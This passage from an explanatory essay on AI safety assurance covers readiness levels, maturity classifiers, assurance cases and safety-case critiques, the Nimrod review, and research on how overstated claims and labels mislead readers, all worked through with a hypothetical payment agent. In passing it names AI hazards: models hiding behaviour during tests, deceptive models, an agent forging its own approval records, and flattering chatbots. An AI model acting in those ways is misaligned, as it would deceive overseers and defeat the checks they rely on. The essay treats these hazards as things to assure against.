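By the least-mature-part rule, the safeguard is at level 4, because the detector has only ever run in the laboratory. The average is 6.3, which would wrongly suggest that somebody had demonstrated the whole safeguard in a realistic simulation. If the detector misses the twelve instalments for the chairs, the other two parts can't make up for it, however mature they are, because a $100 payment wouldn't trigger either of them.

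An average is also easy to inflate. If the company counts its log-in page and its receipt generator as parts, both at level 9, the average rises to 7.4 even though the detector hasn't changed. The levels only put stages in order. Getting from 4 to 5 might take a week and getting from 7 to 8 a year, so there's no reason to think that an 8 and a 4 are equivalent to two 6s.

Taking the minimum makes the result depend on which parts are listed. Without the detector, the safeguard would be at level 7. GAO's *TRA Guide*, a manual for readiness assessments, therefore asks assessors to write down why they left a technology out. The rule can also be too harsh. If the customer's bank already groups instalments with software at level 9, the company's weak detector matters much less, but the safeguard is still rated 4.

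In other cases the rule gives too high a level, because three parts at level 8 may never have run together. Lavin and colleagues built a recycling app mostly from components already validated in other projects, and they report that combining such components still raises many challenges. A careful assessor would treat the connection between the parts as another part, with its own level.

### Ready for which tasks?

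Driverless trains already carry passengers on some underground lines, but that doesn't make them ready for general railways. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use this example to argue that a readiness level means little until someone has specified the range of tasks. Instead of giving each AI technology a single number, they plot its readiness level against the range of tasks. A flat curve means the technology is almost as ready for broad use as for narrow use, and a steep drop shows where the difficulties begin.

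Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020) introduced these charts in the first edition of the study, *AI Watch*. Its abstract says more general systems cannot reach "low" levels, which the second edition corrects to "high". In 2022, they still found high levels only for fairly narrow technologies. AI has advanced so much since then that many of the ratings are out of date, but the argument for specifying the range of tasks doesn't depend on them.

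For the payment safeguard, a curve might have three points:

| Range of payments | Level |
|---|---|
| Office supplies from 20 approved suppliers, in dollars, each paid in full | 9 |
| Any invoice in dollars that the customer pays in full | 7 |
| Any purchase in any currency, including instalments | 4 |

All three rows could describe the same software on the same day. "Level 9" would be an honest claim if the company stated the range beside it. Without the range, a customer who uses the software to book hotels in euros might rely on evidence that covers only printer paper.

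### Rating maturity from a description

Readiness reviews take up a lot of experts' time, so researchers have tried to automate them. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, published in August, present a classifier that reads a description of an AI project and assigns it a level from 1 to 9. It works in four steps:

1. One language model finds the most realistic setting in which the text reports a demonstration, and gives a provisional level. Plans don't count.
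2. Six other models each look for an admitted weakness in one area: the specification, the existence of the data, their quality, their legality, expert knowledge or the learning method. Each can cap the level at 6 or 4 but must quote the passage that justifies the cap. If the text doesn't mention an area, there is no cap.
3. Ordinary code takes the lowest of these numbers. In a regulated field, the result can't exceed 7 unless the text reports a certification.
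4. A final model reviews everything and may lower the level but not raise it.

Vasquez and colleagues tried the classifier on ten graduate theses from one Mexican institute. They had no expert ratings to compare it with, so nobody knows how often it is right. They could only compare it with simpler methods, in which a single model read the thesis and chose a level:

| Method | Average level | Lowest and highest |
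|---|---|---|
| Original readiness levels, one model | 4.7 | 4 and 6 |
| Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' version, one model | 6.2 | 4 and 7 |
| RAIL's own scale, one model | 4.7 | 3 and 5 |
| RAIL's own scale, full panel of models | 4.5 | 3 and 5 |

Three of the ten theses got a 4 from one method and a 7 from another. One of the 7s went to an algorithm that had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. Vasquez and colleagues consider such ratings inflated, and they are probably right, since few student projects end one step from deployment. A single model also rated the ten theses on the same scale. The full panel lowered only two of those ratings, each by one level, and took about six times as long.

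Vasquez and colleagues summarise a little evidence about the accuracy of an earlier system. Betancourt and colleagues trained language models to estimate readiness through conversation and tested the system on eight prototypes. It agreed exactly with experts on four and came within one level on three more. That is encouraging, but one level can be the difference between running in a simulation and handling real customers' money.

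More fundamentally, a classifier can assess only what an author chose to report. For example, the panel lowered a thesis on detecting tomatoes from level 5 to level 4 because its author had admitted that some categories were much more common than others in the real validation data. If the author had left this out, the thesis would probably have stayed at level 5. Students may have little to gain from such an omission, but a company selling a safeguard has a reason to make one.

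A description can still show that a claimed level is too high. If a sales page advertises level 8 but the technical documents mention only laboratory tests, a reader can reject the claim without contacting the company. However, a reader cannot safely conclude that a claim is correct because the description is consistent with it. For example, a classifier reading Anthropic's instructions to Claude would have had no reason to suspect that the test environment had an open internet connection.

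### What each scale measures

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven evaluation assurance levels. EAL1 means "functionally tested", EAL4 "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", and EAL7 "formally verified design and tested". The product's maker normally writes a security target, which sets out the functions to evaluate and the assumptions about the product's environment. A laboratory then evaluates the product against it.

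A higher EAL means that the laboratory examined those functions more rigorously, not that they protect against more threats. If the security target for the approval step mentioned only single payments above $100, the step could pass at EAL7 and still let the chairs through.

| Scale | What rises with the level | What the highest level can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness levels, 1 to 9 | How close the test environment is to real use | Who did the testing, and whether the requirements were any good |
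| Lavin and colleagues' levels, 0 to 9 | How far the work has gone through a process of reviews, testing and monitoring | Whether anyone without a stake in the product agrees |
| Common Criteria levels, EAL1 to EAL7 | How rigorously a laboratory evaluates the stated functions | Whether the security target covers the threats that matter |
| AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4 | How much the auditors can see and check | Whether the company did well |

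Levels on one of these scales don't convert to levels on another. Even the two readiness scales don't match, although both go up to 9. Vasquez and colleagues match Lavin's level 4 to level 5 on the ordinary scale, so "level 4" is ambiguous without the name of the scale.

None of the four scales directly measures whether people use the system sensibly. Hobbs and colleagues add trust as a second axis for autonomous spacecraft, because such systems take over decisions from human operators, who may rely on them too much or too little. The payment safeguard also depends on how people use it. If a manager approves every request without reading it, the safeguard won't prevent anything, even if all three parts work perfectly.

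A system's rating can change completely depending on what is measured. Vasquez and colleagues describe a scale by Browne and colleagues that sets minimum standards for governance, data, human readiness, alignment and justified confidence. Some commercial systems at technology readiness level 9 scored only 1 on this scale.

### Who did the testing

The definitions of the nine readiness levels specify the test and its setting but not who should run the test. GAO recommends an independent assessment team as a good practice, separate from the level definitions. Its guide also accepts self-assessments for managers' everyday decisions, and these use the same scale.

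In a Navy programme for a radar-jamming pod, two contractors rated their own prototypes, and in July 2019 an independent Navy team examined those ratings along with further information. A "level 6" from a contractor would have looked the same as a "level 6" from the Navy team. GAO warns that contractors may be too optimistic about maturity, especially before the government awards a contract. Organisations also interpret terms such as "relevant environment" differently, which leaves room for optimistic ratings.

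Lavin and colleagues' reviews have a similar gap, since the panels come from the team and its stakeholders. The sample card in the 2020 version rates a solar panel optimiser at level 7, with Lavin as its research owner and Renard, who worked for the same company, as the reviewer. A reader could find this out because the card names them both, but not from the level alone.

A safeguard can therefore be further along on the readiness scale than on the four maturity levels, or the reverse. If the payment company runs its threshold check with real customers for a year and nobody else examines it, the check may be at readiness level 9, but the safety claim is only tested locally. If an outside laboratory attacks the instalment detector on a developer's computer, its findings are externally validated even though the detector is still at readiness level 4. A buyer needs to know both who tested the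 safeguard and how realistic the test was.

### When a level lapses

Hobbs and colleagues explain that NASA qualifies a spacecraft design once, however many copies engineers build, as long as the design doesn't change. This approach suits a fuel valve better than an AI agent that its developer updates every few weeks. The experts GAO consulted thought a readiness rating stays useful for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology evolves.

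Lavin and colleagues are stricter about changes, requiring any altered component of a deployed system to return to level 7 or lower and advance through the later levels again. Under the least-mature-part rule, the whole system drops to that level too. If the payment company replaces the language model inside its agent, the agent loses its level 9 until the team has repeated the integration tests and the later steps. The new model's success in other products doesn't count, because maturity doesn't carry over from one product to another. Vasquez and colleagues build the same principle into their classifier.

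Changing a safeguard's configuration can raise its rating while reducing the customer's protection. Suppose a customer's finance team switches off the instalment detector because it slows down month-end payments. The remaining parts are at levels 8 and 7, so the safeguard's rating under the least-mature-part rule rises from 4 to 7. To avoid this, the company would have to rate the safeguard against its full specification, including instalments, and treat a missing part as a failure to meet it.

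A level can lapse even if the software doesn't change. GAO's guide calls for reassessing an established technology if it will operate in a new environment. When a British hospital starts using the agent to pay in pounds, that use needs its own rating, though the level for dollar payments still stands. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues add that assessors may have to reconsider even a level 9 if widespread use reveals a safety problem.

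Strict rules like these could make high levels almost unattainable for AI products. If the payment company changes its model every month and wants three months of reliable operation before it claims level 9, it will never reach that level. Exempting small changes would help. Similarly, a Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version, but the maker can extend it to a slightly changed one by showing that the changes don't affect security.

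That is harder to show for a system that learns from data. A developer can usually show that a new receipt layout doesn't affect the threshold check. But retraining the instalment detector on one more month of invoices could change its response to any payment, a problem Lavin and colleagues describe as "changing anything changes everything". The company could keep the threshold check in separate code that rarely changes and claim level 9 for that part alone, with the version and date, while the detector's level continues to rise and fall.

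## How assurance cases record what has been shown

A readiness level is a single number, so a buyer who sees "level 8" can't tell which part of the evidence is weak. An assurance case gives more detail because it records what each piece of evidence is supposed to support. A safety case, such as DeepMind's, is one kind of assurance case, and the same structure can support claims about security and other properties.

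Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how Britain's offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets a safety goal, and the company chooses how to meet it and argues that it has.

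The argument in an assurance case matters because tests alone justify little confidence. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), n hours of testing without a failure give only even odds of another n hours without one. After the same test, someone who already had good reason to be 95% confident that the program has no critical faults can expect about another 10n hours without a critical failure. Much of the work in an assurance case goes into justifying that prior confidence.

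### Goal Structuring Notation

An assurance case has three parts. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "version 2.3 holds every payment above $100 until a person approves it". Evidence is a record of what somebody observed, such as a test log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A company that gives its customers only 400 pages of test results has given them evidence but no argument.

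Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the early 1990s. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite 2014 evidence that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. The main symbols below come from SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). (SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering group.)

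| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Goal | A claim |
| Parallelogram | Strategy | An explanation of how several smaller claims support a larger one |
| Circle | Solution | A reference to a piece of evidence |
| Oval with the letter A | Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Hollow diamond below a goal or strategy | Undeveloped | The author has not developed this line of argument |
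| Cross over any symbol | Defeated | Somebody has successfully challenged this part |

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a "goal" is a claim the author asserts, not something the company hopes to achieve. Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it. They can't form a loop, so no claim can end up supporting itself. When several smaller claims sit under a larger one, the author asserts that together they are enough to establish it.

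Diagramming an argument in the notation makes it easier to follow and challenge, but SCSC warns that this doesn't establish that the argument is true.

### The case for the payment safeguard

Suppose the payment company wants to establish this top claim:

> Independently checked evidence shows that when customers use version 2.3, fewer than 1 in 100 purchases above $100 go ahead without a person's approval.

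The engineers first define the terms in the top claim. "Version 2.3" means the version customers have run since 1 March, and "approval" means a record made before the money leaves the account. They then divide the claim into four subclaims and look for evidence for each.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule:** requiring approval for payments above $100 is enough to control purchases above $100 | The company's review of 40 unauthorised purchases that customers reported last year, each made in one payment | Supported |
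| **Enforcement:** in tests, the deployed version lets through fewer than 1 in 100 unapproved payments above $100 | A settings record, the company's 2,000 attempts in March and the laboratory's 500 in April, all without a failure | Supported |
| **Realism:** the tests represent customers' real use | None | Undeveloped |
| **Independence:** people independent of the company have checked the evidence | The laboratory's April report | Partly supported |

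The evidence for enforcement is good, because the upper limit of about 0.6% from the laboratory's attempts is below 1 in 100.

Nobody has evidence that the test invoices are realistic, because the company and the laboratory wrote them all and never compared them with invoices that customers receive. The engineers therefore draw a hollow diamond under the realism subclaim to show that it lacks support. The top claim needs all four subclaims, so support for the other three doesn't make it three-quarters established.

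Independence has a smaller problem. The laboratory checked enforcement, but nobody outside the company has looked at the review of the 40 purchases. This is common, according to SCSC: the evidence exists but doesn't cover the whole claim. If the author can't find more, SCSC's advice is to weaken the claim until the evidence fits, then work back up the diagram and revise every claim that depends on it. After doing this, the company can say:

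> Independently checked tests show that version 2.3 lets through fewer than 1 in 100 unapproved payments above $100 under the test conditions. Our own review suggests that this rule is enough to control purchases above $100.

Under the four-level scheme, the first sentence is externally validated. That label is correct, but a customer who saw only the label wouldn't know about the hollow diamond. To remove the diamond, the company could compare the suppliers, currencies and payment terms in its test invoices with those in a sample of real ones.

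### Stricter steps in Assurance 2.0

In many assurance cases, the smaller claims strongly suggest the larger one without guaranteeing it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter method, which the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case later used. Under this method, the smaller claims in each step of a finished case should guarantee the larger one wherever possible, and the person writing the case should explain why they do. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this because a gap in the reasoning may hide a flaw in the system.

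Dividing a claim into subclaims usually requires a "side claim" that the list is complete. For the payment company, the side claim is that the four subclaims cover everything that could make the top claim false. The side claim is false because none of them rules out the agent writing its own approval records. The company would have to add a fifth subclaim, that only people can create approval records, and find evidence for it.

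The method also requires authors to separate what they measured from what they conclude. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, an analyst reports that a system "passed N tests" and infers that it is reliable. But almost any system will pass N tests eventually if nobody counts the failures in between. The analyst therefore claims instead that the system handled N successive demands without a failure and that no other failures were observed. An unreliable system would be much less likely to produce this evidence.

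This illustrates a general test for evidence: how much more likely is it if the claim is true than if the claim is false? One common measure, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the two probabilities:

> (P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) / (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose no customer complained about an unapproved payment in March. That might be 98% likely if the safeguard works and 80% likely if it doesn't, because few customers check their statements. The measure is then 0.18 / 1.78, or about 0.1. For the laboratory's 500 clean attempts, the measure is above 0.99, because that result would be certain if the step never failed in tests but would have only about a 0.004% chance if it failed 2% of the time.

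Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating such numbers in most cases. They consider rough judgements such as "low" and "high" good enough, since the main benefit comes from having to imagine what the evidence would look like if the claim were false.

### What one defeater does to the claim

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it or a step in the argument. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't justify the claim, which may still be true. For example, the company may have checked its test-scoring software only on version 2.2, although the approval requirements changed in version 2.3. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

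The office chairs bought in instalments are a rebutting defeater, because they show that a rule about payments doesn't control all purchases. The company's review missed this because it covered only purchases that customers had noticed and reported. The engineers draw a cross over the rule subclaim. Only the first sentence of the company's statement survives, and it should now specify single payments:

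> Independently checked tests show that version 2.3 lets through fewer than 1 in 100 unapproved single payments above $100 under the test conditions.

The enforcement evidence is as good as before, because one order of chairs hasn't changed any test result. But the claim it supports is less useful to a customer who worries about large purchases.

The company could try to refute the defeater, perhaps by showing that the chairs were a bookkeeping error and that no supplier offers instalments. It could also change the agent so that it adds up all payments for one order, then gather new evidence for the new version. Otherwise, it would have to treat instalments as a residual doubt (one that remains after the analysis) and decide whether to accept it.

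Whether that is reasonable depends on how many purchases are split into instalments. Assume the company has evidence that the laboratory test is realistic, so the laboratory's 0.6% limit applies to customers. If 0.1% of purchases above $100 are split into small instalments, and all of them avoid approval, the total is only about 0.7%. The company could accept the doubt and keep its limit of 1 in 100. If 3% are split, instalments alone break the limit, and accepting the doubt would mean accepting a false claim.

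Bloomfield and Rushby require somebody to examine each residual doubt and make a conscious decision about it. A finished case can leave some doubts, but its authors must be confident that none of them would change the decision it supports. Some doubts concern events the developer can't control, such as suppliers introducing instalments next year. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which adapts the method for advanced AI, calls these contextual doubts and suggests monitoring the system in use as one way to manage them.

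A finished Assurance 2.0 case can't contain a hollow diamond, because every line of argument has to end in evidence, a declared assumption, a separate case or an accepted doubt. The company might be tempted to relabel "the tests represent real use" as an assumption, which would satisfy this rule. But the argument would be sound only if the assumption were true, so a sceptical reader should probably start with the assumptions.

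### Putting a number on the whole case

If the subclaims are independent and together guarantee the top claim, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each. Four subclaims at 95% give 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and 20 give only about 36%.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using exaggerated numbers early in a project to find the weakest part, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low. Giving the payment company's realism subclaim 5% reduces the total from 81% to about 4%. This drop shows the engineers where to work next, though the 4% isn't a serious estimate.

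Confidence in an assurance case is hard to quantify. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating it, and every one gave implausible results when they slightly changed the proposers' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since presented another method, which they describe as simple, systematic and sound.

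Assurance cases can also count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which "19|20" means that 19 of 20 defeaters have been resolved. This count is easy to manipulate. The payment company could list 19 trivial worries, resolve them all, leave only the instalments unresolved and still report 19|20. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It proposes recording each defeater's severity, the assumptions behind it and the reason for including or dismissing it, so that a reviewer can check whether a dismissal was justified.

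### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for this type of aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to extracts from the official review in *The Nimrod Review* (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre). *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books) quotes the same review as saying that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

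Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, published it in 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found it full of errors and missing the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case became a box-ticking exercise. Haddon-Cave also held QinetiQ partly responsible, so having an independent adviser had evidently not been enough to prevent these failures.

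In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. His list of faults in military safety cases included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that examined only the process. The payment company could easily repeat some of these faults, for example by hiring a consultant to write a 300-page case without asking any finance clerks how invoices are paid.

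Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as writing that a properly prepared safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would start by looking for risks instead of assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

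### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is among the best-known critics of safety cases. Her main worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and explain away the rest. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe has a strong reason to notice reassuring results, as the Nimrod team did when it took confidence from 30 years of flying.

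Bloomfield and Rushby accept that bias is a natural concern. Outside reviewers help, but they usually see a case only occasionally and near the end, when changing the system is expensive. Assurance 2.0 therefore calls for a search for defeaters at every step. A separate team can also write a "countercase", arguing that the top claim is false. Its job is easier than the original team's because one strong defeater is enough. This seems likely to reduce the bias, but countercases had not been systematically evaluated at the time of the 2020 proposal, and Bloomfield and Rushby still planned to do so. A team that wants its product released can also choose defeaters it knows it can rebut.

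Another dispute is about companies' motives. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, takes Leveson to imply that companies favour safety cases for commercial reasons, and replies that complying was neither cheap nor easy and that companies had to take much more responsibility for managing their own risks. That is a good answer to the suggestion that safety cases are an easy option, but it doesn't show that they work, since the Nimrod case was expensive too.

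There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who have spent years developing safety cases, acknowledge that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence, and that industries adopt them because the idea seems sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that it works. A fair comparison would be difficult because industries often adopted safety cases after a disaster, when they were probably changing other rules too, and because major accidents are so rare that a few years without one prove little.

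Habli and colleagues reply that a safety case is mainly a way of thinking about safety, and that problems arise when organisations produce the document without the mindset. The Nimrod safety case fits this description. But the reply makes the method hard to test, because a supporter could attribute any accident to the wrong mindset. The reply would be more convincing if somebody could measure the mindset beforehand and show that organisations with it had fewer accidents.

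A weaker defence doesn't depend on accident statistics. The payment company's diagram showed that nobody had compared the test invoices with real ones, and knowing that can help a reader even if drawing the diagram made the agent no safer.

### What frontier AI safety cases lack

Two proposals, the 2025 BIG argument and the 2026 paper *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply this experience to advanced general-purpose AI, often called frontier AI. Both come from the University of York, where GSN originated, and share an author, Ibrahim Habli, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. The proposals emphasise different gaps, however.

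| | BIG argument | *Clear, Compelling Arguments* |
|---|---|---|
| Main thing missing | The setting in which people will use the model | Evidence from the system's whole life, from design to retirement |
| Typical weak case | "The model lacks this dangerous ability," whatever system it becomes part of | "We tested the finished model and found no serious problem" |
| Proposed remedy | Link claims about the model to claims about the wider system and its ethical effects | Start with hazards, then argue that the developer controlled each one during development, deployment and later use |

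BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli and colleagues illustrate the "integrated" part with an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Sudden large changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm patients. Doctors had made such changes in 3% of the patient cases studied, but the system would have recommended them in 35%. After the developers penalised these changes in training, the figure fell to 8% on the same patient cases. Readers of the assurance case can trace the hazard from the patient to the training method and the result. The case would still need an argument that 8% is acceptable, as it is more than twice the doctors' rate.

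A test of the model alone might never have measured dose changes, because they matter only once the model is advising on patients. Habli and colleagues still see a use for capability tests, because some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting. They want developers to show with high confidence that models don't have these abilities.

Feakins and colleagues object more strongly to how late the argument starts. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the design decisions that made a crash less likely as well as by its test results, whereas frontier AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model. A better case would first address whether the developer could eliminate a hazard, then how to reduce whatever remained, and finally who had accepted the remaining risk. The payment company could eliminate unauthorised payments by letting the agent prepare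 invoices but not pay them. A case that began with tests of the approval step would leave out this option.

They also find missing arguments. One published template uses evidence to support the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a different criticism. He argues that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development, so the two sides may disagree less on this point than they seem to.

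Their own proposal has gaps. Their example case is for the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but it covers only two hazards: deceptive models, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its evidence is published research, not results from a particular system. They present it as an illustration, which is fair, but Assurance 2.0 would require a side claim that no other hazard matters.

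Extreme risks cause a further difficulty because safety engineers commonly combine the probability of harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe could seem infinite. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company can stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. However, if the harm really is infinite, no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to reducing its probability, so the company would still need another way to decide when to stop.

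A model developer can't complete either proposal alone. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can't know every product that will use its model, and Habli and colleagues accept that some risks can't be assessed until the setting is known. The payment company might start with its supplier's evidence about the model, but it would have to supply the argument about invoices, instalments and the people who approve them.

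## How readers mistake one level for another, and how to report a claim

An assurance case can mark which part of a claim lacks support, but most customers never see one. They see a sentence on a sales page, and a small change in its wording can make the claim seem more mature than it is. The table shows four such changes the payment company might make.

| Substitution | What the company writes | What it knows | Corrected sentence |
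|---|---|---|---|
| A policy reported as a practice | "A manager reviews every payment above $100." | The policy requires a review, but some managers may approve requests unread | "Our policy requires a manager to review every payment above $100. We haven't checked how often managers do." |
| A feature reported as an active safeguard | "Our approval step protects every customer." | Version 2.3 includes the step, but customers can switch it off | "Version 2.3 includes an approval step. Customers can switch it off, and we don't know how many have." |
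| A benchmark score reported as safety | "Our agent is 99% safe." | The agent asked for approval in 990 of 1,000 benchmark tasks | "The agent asked for approval in 990 of 1,000 benchmark tasks, each with one invoice in dollars." |
| A commissioned test reported as independent confirmation | "Independent experts have confirmed that the approval step works." | A security firm ran attempts that the company designed | "A security firm ran 300 attempts that we designed, and we approved its report before publication." |

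In each of these cases, the company may have made an honest mistake. Whoever writes the sales page may have read the specification and assumed the engineers had built what it describes. Anthropic made this kind of mistake when it told Claude that a test environment had no internet access.

The security firm's result stays at the tested-locally level, though payment alone wouldn't have kept it there.

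### What overstated medical reports do to readers

The best experimental evidence that such wording matters comes from medicine, where "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results show. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014) describes SPIIN, a randomised trial with 300 experienced clinicians who had published or run trials, or reviewed grant applications. Half read an abstract whose conclusion favoured a cancer treatment, although the trial it reported had found no statistically significant benefit on its main outcome. The other half read a version that the researchers had rewritten without spin.

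Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment an average of 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be tiny or fairly large. They also rated the trials 0.59 points less rigorous. Some of them may have noticed a problem with an abstract and still formed a better opinion of the treatment.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints one of the 30 pairs of abstracts. Both abstracts describe a trial that compared two treatments in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The disease progressed after a median of 5.4 months with treatment A and 3.4 months with B, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.43). The original abstract concludes that A was "at least as effective" as B, while the rewritten one concludes that A was "not more effective". The rewritten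 abstract also adds results that the original left out, such as similar death rates in the two groups, so SPIIN measured the effect of omissions as well as wording.

Patients may be easier to sway than clinicians. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues gave 900 members of an online patient community news stories about drug studies, written with or without spin. Spin raised the rated benefit by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early trials without randomisation and 2.3 for later randomised trials. The researchers also added cautions to the stories without spin, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval, and these may explain some of the difference.

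Adding a caution while leaving the conclusion alone seems to do much less. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) tested this with another 300 clinicians in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*. The added section was at most two sentences long and might warn, for example, that the studies were small and unblinded. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. These readers were experts who may have already allowed for the limitations, but a company still shouldn't count on a limitations section to correct an overstated claim.

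Stating the main result clearly may help more. In a 2017 trial with Japanese primary care doctors, the researchers made sure that every abstract reported its main outcome properly, and overstated conclusions made no significant difference to how beneficial the doctors rated the treatments. Still, a further analysis, *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019), found that 127 of the 286 doctors who read an overstated conclusion rated its validity at 5 out of 10 or higher. Doctors who had led clinical research did better, but they also tended to mark down abstracts that weren't overstated. Only 11% of the doctors invited responded, and they were probably keener readers of research than their colleagues.

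An overstatement can also spread beyond the original document. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 trials from abstract to news story. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to press releases and news items with the same spin. Of the 24 abstracts without spin, only three had press releases that added it.

Many people now ask an AI model to read long documents for them, and spin affects models too. Yun and colleagues gave the SPIIN abstracts to 22 language models available by early 2025. Spin raised every model's rating of the treatment by more than it had raised the clinicians', even when the model was good at recognising spin when asked about it. The models' plain-language summaries also passed the spin on. Newer models may do better, and some changes to the instructions reduced the effect. But a customer who asks a chatbot to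 summarise a system card could well get the developer's most flattering claim in simpler words.

### Labels on AI products

These medical results may not apply to AI safety claims, because people buying a payment agent aren't cancer researchers and safety claims rarely have a main outcome agreed on beforehand. Experiments with labels on AI products are more relevant, but the ones below didn't test whether readers can tell the four maturity levels apart.

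Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group read about an automated adviser with no information about its quality. A second read that a reliable agency had certified the adviser as unbiased, and a third read that a mathematical proof showed it would take account of the investor's preferences. A fourth read about a certified human adviser. The type of assurance barely affected trust, but learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed affected it substantially.

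This suggests that readers can also give strong evidence too little credit. One good investment is weak evidence about an adviser, while a proof covers every case within its assumptions. The money was imaginary, and people might read more carefully before risking their own. But if customers react to safety claims in the same way, the payment company would gain little trust by paying for an outside check, so it has less commercial reason to commission one.

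Tausch and colleagues summarise earlier studies with mixed results. Some found that certification labels had no effect on trust, but another found that seals on shopping websites increased it.

A label's wording can change people's impressions without any new evidence. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgements of specific scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. A company describing a test result should probably use "reliable" or, better, give the result.

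Warnings have a similar weakness. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people talked about a real personal conflict of theirs with a chatbot that tended to flatter users and agree with them. Explicit warnings about this tendency lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people. A customer could likewise believe a warning that the payment agent makes mistakes and still approve its requests without reading them.

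### Matching the claim to the test

Readers can catch substitutions like these with the three questions in Stanford HAI's guide, which cover the claim, the test and whether they match. The guide also distinguishes between a criterion, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which can be measured directly, and a construct, such as intelligence, which is too abstract for that. A good arithmetic score supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but hardly supports the claim that it is intelligent.

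Suppose the payment company writes, "Our agent is responsible with money."

1. **The claim.** Responsibility is a construct. It could include spotting fraud, avoiding waste and asking before large purchases.
2. **The test.** The company checked whether its software holds single payments above $100.
3. **The match.** It is poor, because an agent could pass this test and still pay a fraudulent $90 invoice.

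The company can fix the mismatch by running more tests or by making a narrower claim. For example, it could write, "In 2,000 tests, version 2.3 held every single payment above $100," which needs no new evidence.

A good test doesn't prevent this kind of error. Stanford HAI's guide gives the example of GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions that companies have used to support broad claims about a model's reasoning. Stanford HAI mainly objects to how companies interpret the scores.

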